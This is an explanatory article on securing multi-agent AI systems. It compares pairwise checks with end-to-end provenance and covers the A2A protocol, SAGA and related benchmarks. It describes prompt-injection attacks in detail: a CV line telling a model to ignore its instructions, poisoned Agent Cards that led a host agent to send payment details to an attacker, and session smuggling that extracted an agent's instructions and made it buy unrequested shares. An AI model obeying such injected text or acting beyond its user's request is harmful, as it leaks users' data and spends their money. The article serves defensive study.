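# Security models for multi-agent AI systems: pairwise channels versus end-to-end provenance

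## How work and authority pass between AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools or other agents. In a multi-agent system, agents hand each other work, data and permissions, so an action may happen several steps away from the person who wanted it. Designers protect these systems in two broad ways. Pairwise protection checks each exchange between two parties. End-to-end provenance checks the whole chain of calls, permissions and data behind an action just before it takes effect.

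*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes the cycle in which an agent works. The model plans a step, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action, and the outcome goes back into the model's input for the next round. A tool is anything the agent can call in that cycle, such as a database query, an email function or a payment service. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task into parts and gives them to other agents, which may split them again. The sequence of calls emerges only as the model works through its input, which includes untrusted material, as Muruaga notes in *Bounded Agents* (2026).

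Most of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 had several agents but had not deliberately connected them. Coding assistants were the main exception, because they already start worker agents to handle subtasks in parallel.

### A payment through two agents

Suppose an employee asks agent A, an orchestrator, to pay the supplier invoices in the office inbox. A reads an invoice for €400 and asks agent B, which handles the company's finances, to pay it. B calls the payment tool, which moves the money. A hop is one request sent directly from an agent to another agent or to a tool, so this chain has two hops, from A to B and from B to the payment tool. Both agents are intermediaries because each receives a request and sends another.

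The employee, the two agents and the payment service are all principals, which means that each holds its own credentials and can be bound by a policy. Permission starts with the employee and passes through A to B, and this sequence of principals is the delegation chain. The messages do not form a chain in the same way, because under the Agent2Agent protocol, a common standard for messages between agents, every hop is a new request and the intermediary becomes the direct caller of the next agent (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, 2026). The payment service therefore receives a request from B. The employee's name and wishes reach the service only if someone has designed the system to carry them.

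Parts of the user's task and the user's identity often get lost when one agent hands work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes an orchestrator that summarizes the task and passes on only part of it. The next agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs in but not the user.

Common engineering practice adds to the problem. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a test system on what they took to be the usual pattern, in which the first agent receives one broad bearer token (a credential that works for whoever holds it) and passes it unchanged to other agents and tools. Whether an action is permitted depends on the model's own reasoning. All four attacks they tried succeeded. Three of the four frameworks they examined (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) had no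 built-in way to confine an agent to its task, though they ran the attack scenario only on LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. Both authors work for a company that sells a product in this area, but they fairly note that none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system.

### What the standard protections establish

Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorization determines whether that party may do what it asks. An agent may prove its identity and still have no right to pay a particular supplier. Encryption in transit stops anyone on the network between two parties from reading their messages.

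A digital signature is a value that the sender computes from a message with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and any change to the message makes the check fail. A message authentication code serves a similar purpose but uses a single secret key shared by sender and receiver, so whoever can check a code can also produce one. This does little harm between two parties, since B can tell which codes it made itself. But if A, B and the payment tool all hold the same key, the tool cannot determine which of them produced a given code. Donno and colleagues tested this weakness in a prototype in which an intermediary with the shared key rewrote the permission it had received and generated valid evidence for the new version.

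None of these mechanisms examines what a message means. A fraudulent payment order with a correct signature passes the signature check.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter whose system asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate needs no access to the system, because the system itself feeds the CV to the model. An invoice in an inbox can carry hostile text in the same way.

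The weakness comes from how language models process text. Software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside documents into one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the same network layers process them all. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes the result as the lack of a hard boundary between instructions and data. The model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, regardless of who wrote them.

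Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterized queries, which fix the structure of the command before the user's input goes in, so the input can never become part of the command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this solution does not carry over to language models because natural language has no grammar that marks off commands, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space without an enforced separation.

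The proof concerns perfect prevention. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to rank its user's instructions above other text reduces the number of successful attacks, but a lower rate is not enough for a payment system. David C therefore recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. One such safeguard is a tool gate, which is ordinary code that allows or refuses an action before it takes effect, whatever the model has proposed.

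### The confused deputy

Prompt injection is especially dangerous when the agent that reads the text has permissions the attacker lacks. Such an agent can become a confused deputy, the computer security term for a program tricked into using its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short account of an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

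Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about its use in a file there, so the operators gave it permission to write to the directory. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

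Hardy finds problems with the obvious fixes. The compiler cannot refuse every file outside the user's directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing only the billing file is not enough, because other sensitive files exist and more will follow. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", the user and its own licence, with no way to specify which one it is using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. A user who lacks a capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

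Agent B is in the compiler's position because it has standing permission to make payments and takes requests from parties who may not have that permission. Its case is harder because a model's choices depend on the wording of its input, whereas the compiler followed fixed rules, and because the misleading request may arrive inside an email that nobody presented as a request. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason.

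Even a requester who is not an attacker can ask for more than they are allowed to. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests how well agents recognize such requests. It has 100 tasks, each in two versions with the same request but different company records. In one version the records permit the action, for example a payment to a newly named recipient who has passed verification, and in the other they do not. An agent succeeds only if it completes the work in the first version and does no harm in the second. The best of 11 model configurations did this 59.8% of the time. In 78.3% of violations, the agent opened protected records too early, before any decision about the request.

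Zhao and Lin chose the tasks and made them harder partly based on how models handled them, so 59.8% is not an estimate for everyday office work. However, the tests contained no injected instructions. In a second experiment, they told four models which checks to make, without revealing the results, and success on 12 tasks with restricted records rose to between 97% and 100%. This suggests that the models could apply the rules but often did not look for them.

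### What the payment tool can know

Pairwise protection covers a single hop. It establishes who is calling, whether anyone altered the message, and whether the caller is allowed to make the call. End-to-end provenance is verifiable evidence of the calls, permissions and data that led to an action, checked at the point of action. It has two parts, which Surapani and colleagues record separately. Call provenance shows who asked whom to do what, and on whose authority, while data provenance shows which sources a value or text came from.

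Suppose the €400 invoice contains hidden text with a false account number, and A copies that number into its request to B. The payment tool can then obtain the following information:

| Question for the payment tool | Pairwise protection | Call provenance | Data provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did B send this request, and is it unaltered? | Yes | Not by itself | No |
| Did the employee start this task? | No | Yes | No |
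| Does €400 fall within the employee's permission? | No | Yes, if the record includes the limit | No |
| Did the account number come from an email? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the company owe this money? | No | No | No |

The call record shows no violation in this attack, because the employee did ask for payments, A did pass the job to B, and the amount is within the limit. Call provenance can also support attenuation, the rule that permission may narrow at each hop but never widen. The false payment would satisfy that rule too. Only the history of the account number reveals the fraud. Catching it requires labels that follow the number as agents copy it, and a rule in the payment tool against accounts that appear only in emails.

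The first row shows that pairwise checks are still necessary even with a good record of the chain. Donno and colleagues point out that valid evidence of inherited permission does not authenticate the request that carries it, because an attacker might have copied the evidence from an earlier payment.

### The end-to-end argument

The idea that some checks belong at the endpoints is older than AI agents. Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984) that a communication network cannot fully provide certain functions by itself, because they depend on information that only the applications at its ends have. Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check every packet, but a disk or a computer's memory can still corrupt the file. The reliable method is to read the finished copy back, compute a checksum (a short value derived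 from the contents) and compare it with the original's.

A network at MIT verified a checksum on each hop between gateways, the machines that joined its parts, and programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million while copying data internally, and the checksums missed these errors because they covered only the hops. The swaps corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to find the errors by comparing files with old printed listings.

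A compromised agent between two secure connections resembles a faulty gateway, except that a gateway should pass data on unchanged, whereas an orchestrator has to turn "pay the invoices" into specific orders. The payment tool therefore cannot just compare the first message with the last. It needs evidence that the new request stays within the original permission. Saltzer and colleagues also called their argument "not an absolute rule" and considered checks along the way useful when they make failures less frequent or easier to recover from.

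### Six attackers

Researchers make different assumptions about how much an attacker controls. Muruaga's basic case has one compromised principal at a time, while Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker may control the output of every agent's model. Around the invoice payment, an attack can come from six positions:

1. An outsider on the network has no valid credentials but can intercept messages between A and B, try to change them, or send a copy of an old one again. If the outsider steals a bearer token, the token works.
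2. An authenticated but malicious partner is a genuine agent with its own credentials, perhaps one that belongs to a supplier. It passes every identity check and then sends harmful requests.
3. Hostile text relayed by honest agents needs no control over any agent. The attacker writes an invoice or a web page, and A and B carry its contents onward in properly authenticated messages.
4. A compromised intermediary is A or B under an attacker's control, together with its keys. It can alter or invent requests and sign them correctly.
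5. An agent with too much permission can do damage without forging anything. In Dantuluri and Sundi's simulations, a compromised agent with a broad bearer token could reach all 8,100 available actions, against an average of 1.5 when its credential covered only its task. Narrow permissions can also combine badly: Muruaga's example is an agent that may read confidential documents and may send external email, and so can leak the documents.
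6. An authorized signer who lies has every right to approve invoices and approves a false one. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, distinguish this role from that of an agent which merely relays an approval or requests the payment. The signature is valid and the chain is complete, but the company does not owe the money.

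## The A2A protocol and attacks by an authenticated partner

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different companies find each other and exchange work. Google introduced it in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, and more than 100 companies supported the project by April, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). A2A covers requests between agents, while a separate standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), covers an agent's calls to its tools.

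A2A's protections are pairwise, meaning each agent checks only the party it deals with directly. Agents do not see each other's reasoning, memory or tools, so companies can cooperate without revealing how their systems work. But Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A2ABreak*, a security analysis of version 1.0, that a client therefore cannot verify what a partner does with a task or the data it receives.

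### One request, step by step

Suppose the company in the invoice example hands its finances to an outside accounting firm, which runs agent B. Agent A, the orchestrator, has to find B and ask it to pay the €400 invoice. In A2A's terms, A is the client and B is the server.

A starts with B's Agent Card, a file that describes B's identity, network address, skills and accepted authentication methods. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every server to provide one. A can fetch the card from a standard location on the firm's domain or look it up in a registry, or a developer can configure it in advance.

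Version 1.0 allows the firm to sign the card but does not require it. The signing software first puts the card's fields in a fixed order and removes unnecessary spaces, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. It then signs those bytes with the firm's private key. A prepares the card in the same way before checking the signature.

A still has to decide whose keys to trust. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, notes that operators need their own rules about which signers to accept, where to get the signers' keys, and what to do when someone revokes a key. The signature may include a link to the public key, but an attacker can sign a false card and link to the attacker's own key. Lotfi and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring such links and using only keys from sources the client has already configured.

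Even a trusted signature does not show that B can do what its card claims, because the firm writes the list of skills itself. A dishonest agent could sign its card correctly, advertise skills it lacks, collect confidential data and return invented results. Lotfi and colleagues found no rule against this in version 1.0. They suggest that an independent party should vouch for skills used in sensitive work, though this would not show how the agent behaves on a given day.

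The card also lists how clients can authenticate. A2A supports five types of scheme:

- an API key, which is a secret string that identifies the client;
- standard web authentication, with a password or a bearer token;
- OAuth 2.0, in which a separate server issues tokens with limited permissions;
- OpenID Connect, which adds proof of identity to OAuth;
- mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates when they connect.

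A gets its credential outside A2A, for example from the accounting firm's token server. It then opens an encrypted connection, which the specification requires for production systems. The specification also recommends that A check B's certificate against trusted authorities.

A sends its message, "Pay this invoice", with the credential attached. B must authenticate every request and then decide whether A is authorized to make it. The specification leaves that decision to the accounting firm's policy, which can depend on the skill, the action, the data involved and the permissions in A's token.

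If the work takes time, B creates a task, a record with a unique identifier and a status such as "working" or "completed". A can use the identifier to check on the task, cancel it or subscribe to updates, and B must check A's permission each time. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity tools for agents, explains that B must do this before any lookup that could reveal whether the task exists. A stranger who guesses the identifier should learn nothing from the reply.

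Conversations have weaker protection than tasks. A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier, which B can use to recall what A said earlier. Lotfi and colleagues found no rule that ties a context to the client that started it. If another of the firm's clients learned A's context identifier, it could authenticate as itself and start a new task in that context. B's answer might reveal A's business data, and the intruder's messages would remain in the history that B uses for A's next task. The proposed solution is for B to record each context's owner and reject other clients unless the owner has agreed to share it.

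### When a task stops to ask for permission

B may discover partway through a task that it needs a person's approval, or a token it does not have. In version 1.0, B then moves the task to the status "authorization required" and explains what it needs. A can supply the authorization, question the request, refuse it or ask someone else.

If A is working for another agent, it can move its own task to the same status. The request travels up the chain, one hop at a time, until it reaches someone who can decide. AGNTCY gives the example of an engineer who asks an orchestrator to find out why an online checkout is slow and to fix it if that is safe. The orchestrator brings in a specialist agent, which reads the logs and concludes that the payment service needs a restart. Company policy requires approval for restarts, so the specialist's task stops, and then the orchestrator's task stops too. The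 engineer sees a request for a specific restart and can judge it against the original goal.

The A2A Protocol specification recommends sending the credential directly to the agent that needs it, over a secure channel outside the A2A messages. That agent may resume work as soon as the credential arrives. Agents can agree to pass credentials through the chain instead, but this exposes them to every agent along the way. In that case the specification recommends encrypting the credential and making it usable only by the agent that asked for it.

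The protocol does not define what the approval means. AGNTCY quotes a working draft, written after version 1.0, which states that A2A "does not define the scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the answer. If the employee approves B's request to pay €400, for example, A2A does not specify whether B may pay other invoices too, when the approval expires, or how the employee can withdraw it. The draft does warn that agents should not assume an approval covers later messages in the same task, but it leaves the approval's meaning to the agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an extension to the protocol.

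A2A also has no standard way to bind a credential to a task. A developer can add such a binding, but without it a credential that B received for one invoice might work for another.

An A2A message also has no field that names the operation or skill the client wants, so B has to work this out from the text. A tool gate in front of a payment tool can check the tool's name in the call against a list, but a similar gate between A and B would have only a sentence to check, such as "Please take care of this invoice".

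AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the client declares the operation it wants and the resources involved. B would use the declaration only to narrow A's existing permissions, since otherwise A could gain permissions by declaring them. B would also have to compare the declaration with the work B performs. A second proposal is a signed approval that names the agent, the task, the permitted action and an expiry time. Neither was a standard in August 2026. Even with both, a server could check that the engineer had approved this restart, but it could not check whether the restart complied with an instruction like "fix it if that's safe".

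### A request for credentials from an unknown agent

Because the direct caller changes at each hop, the user may not know who is asking for permission. Lotfi and colleagues show how a malicious intermediary could exploit this. In their example, a user gives a task to agent A, A passes it to a malicious agent B, and B passes part of it to agent C. C asks for a credential to access an outside service, and the request goes back through B and A to the user. The user sees only that A wants authorization, because nothing in the protocol shows that C made the request or that B relayed it.

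The service that issues the credential has the same problem, because A2A gives it no information about who started the chain or which agents are behind the request. If the credential passes through B, B can keep a copy and use it for something else. The proposed defense combines a signed token that names the original user and every agent in between with credentials that work only for the intended agent.

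These findings come from an analysis of the specification's text. Lotfi and colleagues used language models to turn the text into 929 separate statements, and then into a state machine with 37 states (the situations an A2A exchange can be in) and 76 transitions (the events that lead from one state to another). They searched the state machine for attacks by a participant that follows every rule, assuming that everyone had turned on all the optional protections. They found 15 distinct candidates. Experts confirmed 11 and rejected the other four because existing rules already prevented them.

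The researchers also built formal models of three gaps: contexts without owners, lost identity and unverified skills. In each model, software found a sequence of permitted steps that led to a security violation, and the proposed fix prevented it. They did not attack working systems, where developers may have added protections. They reported the first two gaps to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on changes to the specification.

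### What workload identity adds

Anyone can publish an Agent Card that makes false claims. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) describes a way to connect the card to the software that serves it, using SPIFFE, a standard for giving each workload (a running program) an identity that other programs can verify. The SPIRE software checks workloads and issues their certificates.

The design is for Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of machines. An administrator decides which workload may serve a particular Agent Card. When the workload starts, a small setup program obtains a certificate from SPIRE and signs the card with the matching private key. A separate controller checks the signature, reads the workload's identity from the certificate and compares it with the administrator's choice. If the two differ, the controller can log a warning, or it can mark the card as untrusted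 and cut off most of the workload's network traffic.

This check prevents another program in the cluster from copying the payment agent's card and posing as it. The program would have a different SPIFFE identity, so its signature would not match. An ordinary card signature shows only which key signed the card, but this check also shows that the key belongs to the approved workload.

The check does not establish who wrote the card. If an attacker breaks into the system that builds and installs the firm's software and changes the card before the workload starts, the setup program signs the altered card with the workload's genuine key, and every check passes. Red Hat is exploring a second signature, made when the software is built, that would identify the build process the card came from. An attacker would then have to compromise both the build process and the running workload's identity.

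Two signatures would still not protect against a dishonest firm, which could write a harmful card, build it properly and serve it from the right workload. Workload identity also does not establish which user a request is for, because the certificate identifies a program.

### Agent Card poisoning

A card can do harm before its owner receives any work. In March 2026 Keysight, which sells network and security testing products, demonstrated this in *Agent Card Poisoning*. The test system had a host agent that planned hotel bookings and a remote agent that offered to make them. The host's model could send data to websites, delegate tasks and run code. The attacker owned the remote agent and hid instructions in the description on its card.

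The host downloaded the Agent Cards of all remote agents in advance. Later a user asked for a hotel room and supplied a name, travel dates and payment card details. To plan the booking, the host gave its model the request, a list of tools and the full text of every Agent Card. The model followed the hidden instructions and first sent the complete booking, including the payment details, to an address the attacker controlled. It then delegated the booking as the user expected.

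This is prompt injection through a file that developers may regard as simple configuration data. A signature would not have prevented it, because the attacker did publish the card. Encryption would not have prevented it either, since it would only have protected the stolen data on its way to the attacker. Because the host gave its model every card at once, a poisoned card might also affect bookings intended for other agents, though Keysight did not test this.

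Keysight attributes the problem to hosts that put cards into a model's input without a strict boundary between data and instructions. It proposes no specific defence and ends by describing the attack simulations it has added to its CyPerf testing product. The demonstration shows that the attack can work but gives no success rate. A strict boundary inside the model is hard to achieve, for the same reasons that prompt injection is hard to prevent in general. A tool gate that let the host send booking data only to approved addresses would be more dependable, because it would have blocked the model's first step whatever the card contained.

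### Agent session smuggling

A partner can also behave normally at first and attack during the conversation. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described this attack in 2025 and named it agent session smuggling. A client sends a legitimate request, and the malicious partner sends its own instructions over the open session before answering. A2A allows a server to ask for more information during a task, so additional messages are not suspicious in themselves.

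The researchers built a financial assistant for two demonstrations. It could see a user's investments and buy shares, and it got market news from a research assistant that they had made malicious.

In the first attack, the user looked at a portfolio and then asked the financial assistant for news about the AI market. The financial assistant forwarded the request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of apparently harmless questions. In answering them, the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. The research assistant then delivered the news. The developer's screen showed the whole exchange, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the final answer.

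The second demonstration used the same kind of request for news. The research assistant told the financial assistant that the work required further steps, and the financial assistant bought 10 shares the user had not asked for. The attacker had to know about the share-buying tool, which it could have learned about from public information or from the first attack.

Every message in both demonstrations came from the partner the financial assistant had chosen to contact. The partner did not need to steal a credential, alter anyone's message or break encryption. Because it was an agent with a language model, it could adapt each question to the previous answer, which hidden text in a document cannot do.

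Unit 42 recommends four defences:

1. The system should ask a person to confirm sensitive actions through a channel that the model cannot influence, such as a notification on the user's phone.
2. The client should record the purpose of the original request and end the session if the partner strays from it.
3. Agents should present verifiable credentials, such as signed Agent Cards.
4. The interface should show users what their agent is doing, including its tool calls.

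The demonstrations did not test any of these defenses. Confirmation would probably have stopped the share purchase, since a request to buy 10 shares would look odd to someone who asked for news. It would not have stopped the first attack unless the system also treated ordinary replies to a partner as sensitive. Checking the purpose of each message could help there, but a question about the user's investments may seem relevant to a market briefing. Signed cards prevent impersonation, but Unit 42 acknowledges that they do not protect against a subverted trusted agent.

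Unit 42 had not seen the attack outside its own tests. It considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents, and it sells products for detecting such attacks. It also states that the research reveals no vulnerability in A2A. Lotfi and colleagues report 11 vulnerabilities in the protocol, but they were looking for a different kind of problem, missing rules that a new version could add, such as rules about who owns a context. Session smuggling depends on a client that trusts what its partner writes, which could happen under any protocol that lets two agents hold a conversation.

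### A2ASecBench

The two companies showed that particular attacks were possible. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured how often six attacks succeeded in *A2ASecBench*, a security benchmark for A2A systems. They built their test system on the A2A project's official sample code. In it, a host agent passed work to three remote agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They adapted the system to travel, healthcare and finance, and used a language model to generate attacks suited to each field.

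They then repeated four of the attacks with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a commonly used filter, placed between the user and the system. The ranges below cover the three fields.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Success rate | Success rate with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCard spoofing | Publishes close imitations of a genuine agent's card | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | Runs an agent with functions that its card does not mention | 100% | Not tested |
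| Half-open task flooding | Starts many tasks that wait for more input, and never supplies it | 100% | 85–91% |
| Cycle overflow | Causes agents to pass work around in a loop | 100% | 66–73% |
| Agent-side request forgery | Sends a file link that leads to a remote agent's internal network | 100% | 23–48% |
| Artifact-triggered script injection | Returns a document that contains a script for the user's browser | 100% | 91–94% |

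In the spoofing test, a model had to pick the one genuine card from a set that included ten imitations. The attack's success rate is an average over five models, of which Grok 4 resisted best. Random guessing would choose an imitation 91% of the time, so the models did only slightly better than chance. Ordinary software should do this task, because it can check a signature against a list of trusted publishers without judging how convincing a card looks.

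Cloaking is harder to address with signatures because the agent's card is genuine but omits some of what the agent can do. The researchers placed one such agent in a group of honest ones and counted the attack as successful if the system did not detect it. Performance on normal tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

In the request forgery attack, a malicious user sends the host an internal link. The host forwards it to a remote agent, which opens it with its own permissions and returns internal data. Both agents act as confused deputies. In script injection, a malicious remote agent sends a script through the host to the user. Li and colleagues recommend instructing the host's model to reject internal links and remove scripts. Ordinary code could also do both, without relying on the model to follow its instructions.

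The filter worked best against request forgery, probably because an internal address is easy to recognize. The paper argues that such filters do not account for how agents interact or how tasks progress. For flooding and loops, it suggests limiting how many waiting tasks each client may have and how many times agents may pass work along.

The 100% results call for some caution. The tests used sample code from 2025, before version 1.0, and developers write samples to demonstrate features rather than to withstand attacks. Some tests also had lenient criteria for a successful attack. Script injection, for example, counted as a success when the document reached the client agent, whether or not a browser ran the script. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026), a later benchmark, classes the tasks in A2ASecBench as having a bounded number of steps, so the results do not show how far an attack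 would spread in a long project.

The attacks also work outside A2A. Li and colleagues recreated all six in the Agent Network Protocol, a competing standard, where spoofing succeeded 98% of the time and the other five succeeded every time. In LangGraph, which has no comparable way for agents to discover each other, they tried loops, request forgery and script injection, and all three succeeded every time.

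## SAGA: owner-approved contact between pairs of agents

A2A leaves each server to decide which clients to accept. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Security Architecture for Governing Agentic systems, in which an agent's owner makes that decision in advance and cryptography helps enforce it. Like A2A's protections, SAGA's checks are pairwise.

SAGA has three roles. A user is a person who owns agents and gives them tasks. An agent acts under its owner's authority. The Provider is a central service that keeps a registry of users and agents and checks whether one agent may contact another. Agents send messages directly to each other, not through the Provider.

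In the invoice example, the employee owns agent A, and an accountant at the outside firm owns agent B. The accountant's rules determine whether A can contact B to ask it to pay €400.

### The contact policy

A contact policy is a list of rules. Each rule names an agent or a group of agents and sets a budget, which is the number of keys a matching agent may obtain for making contact. In one of Syros and colleagues' examples, any agent from a certain company gets 25 keys, any calendar agent from that company gets 10, and Alice's calendar agent gets 15. Alice's calendar agent matches all three rules but gets 15 keys because the most specific rule applies. An agent that matches no rule gets no keys.

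Owners can change their rules at any time, block a particular agent or deactivate their own agents. They cannot deactivate anyone else's.

The policy covers only incoming contact. The accountant can choose which agents may contact B, but the employee has no similar list of agents that A may contact. SAGA would therefore have done little against Unit 42's session smuggling attack, in which the victim's agent contacted the malicious one. The victim's contact policy would not have applied, and the malicious agent would have set the limits on the conversation.

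### From registration to conversation

The protocol has seven steps:

1. The accountant registers with the Provider, using an email address, a passphrase and a certificate from an outside authority. An identity service confirms that the accountant is a person, so that agents cannot open accounts by themselves.
2. The accountant registers B's name, device, network address, contact policy and public keys. These include a long-term access key and a batch of one-time keys. B keeps the matching private keys. The accountant signs B's details and each one-time key, and the Provider checks the signatures and signs B's record. The employee registers A in the same way.
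3. A asks the Provider for access to B. The Provider finds the rule that applies to A and checks that A has some budget left. It then sends A the details of B and a single one-time key, and reduces A's budget by one.
4. A checks the accountant's signatures and opens an encrypted connection to B. Both agents present certificates.
5. A sends B the one-time key and its own record with the Provider's signature. B checks them, and both agents compute a shared secret key.
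6. B creates an access control token and encrypts it with the shared key. The token contains a random number, the time of issue, an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and A's public access key.
7. A attaches the token to every request. B checks that it issued the token to A, that the token is still valid and that A has requests left. When the token runs out, A has to get another one-time key from the Provider.

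The shared key in step 5 comes from a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which two parties compute the same secret without sending it. Suppose A's private access key is *a* and its public key is *gᵃ*, while B's private one-time key is *s* and its public key is *gˢ*, with all calculations modulo a large prime number. A computes (*gˢ*)*ᵃ* and B computes (*gᵃ*)*ˢ*, which are equal. Someone who sees only the public keys cannot feasibly compute this shared value. The agents derive an encryption key from the shared value.

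The token is safer than a bearer token because B compares the access key inside it with the caller's identity. A thief who copies the token also needs A's private keys to use it.

The budget and the request limit together cap how many requests A can send B. With 15 one-time keys and 10 requests per token, A can send at most 150 before the accountant has to renew the budget.

Syros and colleagues describe a token as specific to one task, but none of its fields identifies a task. Both agents are supposed to discard the token when the task is finished, so the restriction depends on B recognizing when that happens.

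### Eight attacks by a malicious agent

Syros and colleagues implemented eight attacks on an agent. The table describes them as attacks on B:

| What the malicious agent does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Connects without a valid certificate | The encrypted connection fails |
| Connects without a one-time key or token | B ends the session |
| Presents an expired or used-up token | B closes the connection |
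| Presents another agent's signed record as its own | The signature check fails |
| Uses a token that B issued to another agent | B finds that the access key does not match |
| Asks to contact B against B's policy | The Provider refuses to supply a one-time key |
| Tries to register copies of itself | The identity service requires a person |
| Contacts B with a valid token | B accepts requests until the token runs out |

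The last attack succeeds for a limited time. The accountant can shorten that time by blocking the attacker, but first has to notice that something is wrong.

A request limit does not help much when a malicious agent can get sensitive data with a single request. A transcript in Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, shows a malicious agent asking another agent for its owner's travel expenses, email address and bank account number, supposedly for a reimbursement. The other agent supplied all three in its first reply.

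An attacker who takes over A gets A's private keys and unused tokens, and can contact every agent that accepts A. A copy of A on another machine would have the same access. SAGA limits the damage by giving out one-time keys individually, but B cannot tell the attacker from the real A.

In the slides for a conference talk also titled *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) report formal proofs that the protocol authenticates agents when they register and communicate, and that it keeps their communication secret. They modelled the protocol in Verifpal and ProVerif, two programs for analysing security protocols. The proofs hold even if an attacker can intercept and invent messages, provided the attacker cannot break the underlying cryptography. The slides list prompt injection as a non-goal and trust between users as an assumption.

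*MAGIQ* (Avizeh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) notes that SAGA's proofs cover the messages but provide no security model for how owners define contact policies or how the system enforces them. The proofs do not establish, for example, that an agent can never exceed its budget.

### The cost of the checks

Most of SAGA's cryptographic operations take a few milliseconds. Registering a user or an agent takes the Provider about 200 milliseconds, but this happens only once. The main recurring cost is the trip to the Provider for a new one-time key. For *m* requests with a limit of *Q* requests per token, Syros and colleagues calculate the total overhead as

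(round trip to the Provider + cryptography) × ⌈*m*/*Q*⌉

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. A hundred requests with a limit of 10 therefore require 10 trips. A higher limit saves time but gives a compromised agent more requests before it has to return to the Provider.

In SAGA's evaluation, pairs of agents successfully scheduled a meeting, compiled an expense report and wrote a blog post. With the agents in Europe and Asia and the Provider on the US west coast, SAGA added 0.165 seconds per task. The language models took between 27 seconds and six minutes, so the overhead was below 0.6% of the total in every case.

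In the later slides, Syros and colleagues estimate that the central Provider can serve about 270 million agents when it divides its database into seven parts, each with backup copies.

### A malicious Provider

SAGA's design assumes that the Provider may try to learn who contacts whom but will follow the protocol. Laws and colleagues, two of whom helped design SAGA, examined what happens if the Provider does not follow it. "Byzantine" in their paper's title is the technical term for components that may deviate from their instructions in any way, including by sending false information.

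They divided the Provider into three parts: the software that handles requests, the engine that applies contact policies, and the database. They then gave an attacker control of one part at a time and carried out 16 successful attacks. Several of these defeat the protections described above:

- The Provider gives a malicious agent all of B's one-time keys at once, so the agent can start new sessions without asking again.
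- It skips the identity check, so nobody can trace a malicious agent to a person.
- It ignores B's contact policy and lets a forbidden agent through.
- It tells an owner that it has revoked an agent, but does nothing.

Other attacks stole email addresses and passwords, or made an agent unreachable by deleting its keys.

A malicious Provider should not be able to read conversations between agents or replace B's keys with its own, because B keeps its private keys and A checks the accountant's signatures. This protection requires a certificate authority independent of the Provider. In Syros and colleagues' prototype, the authority was part of the Provider, so an attacker who controlled both could certify a false key in the accountant's name. Laws and colleagues did not test this attack.

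They propose four defenses. The throughput figures are for the most common type of request, an agent asking to contact another agent.

| Design | How it works | Throughput compared with SAGA | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA-BFT | Several copies of the Provider must agree on each operation | About 1% | Fewer than a third of the copies are malicious |
| SAGA-MON | The cloud operator compares requests and replies with changes in the database | About 95% | The operator has reliable logs |
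| SAGA-AUD | Owners send test requests to which they know the correct answers | About 85% | The Provider cannot recognize the tests |
| SAGA-HYB | Sensitive agents use SAGA-BFT, and others use cheaper protections | Varies with the mix | Operators know which agents are sensitive |

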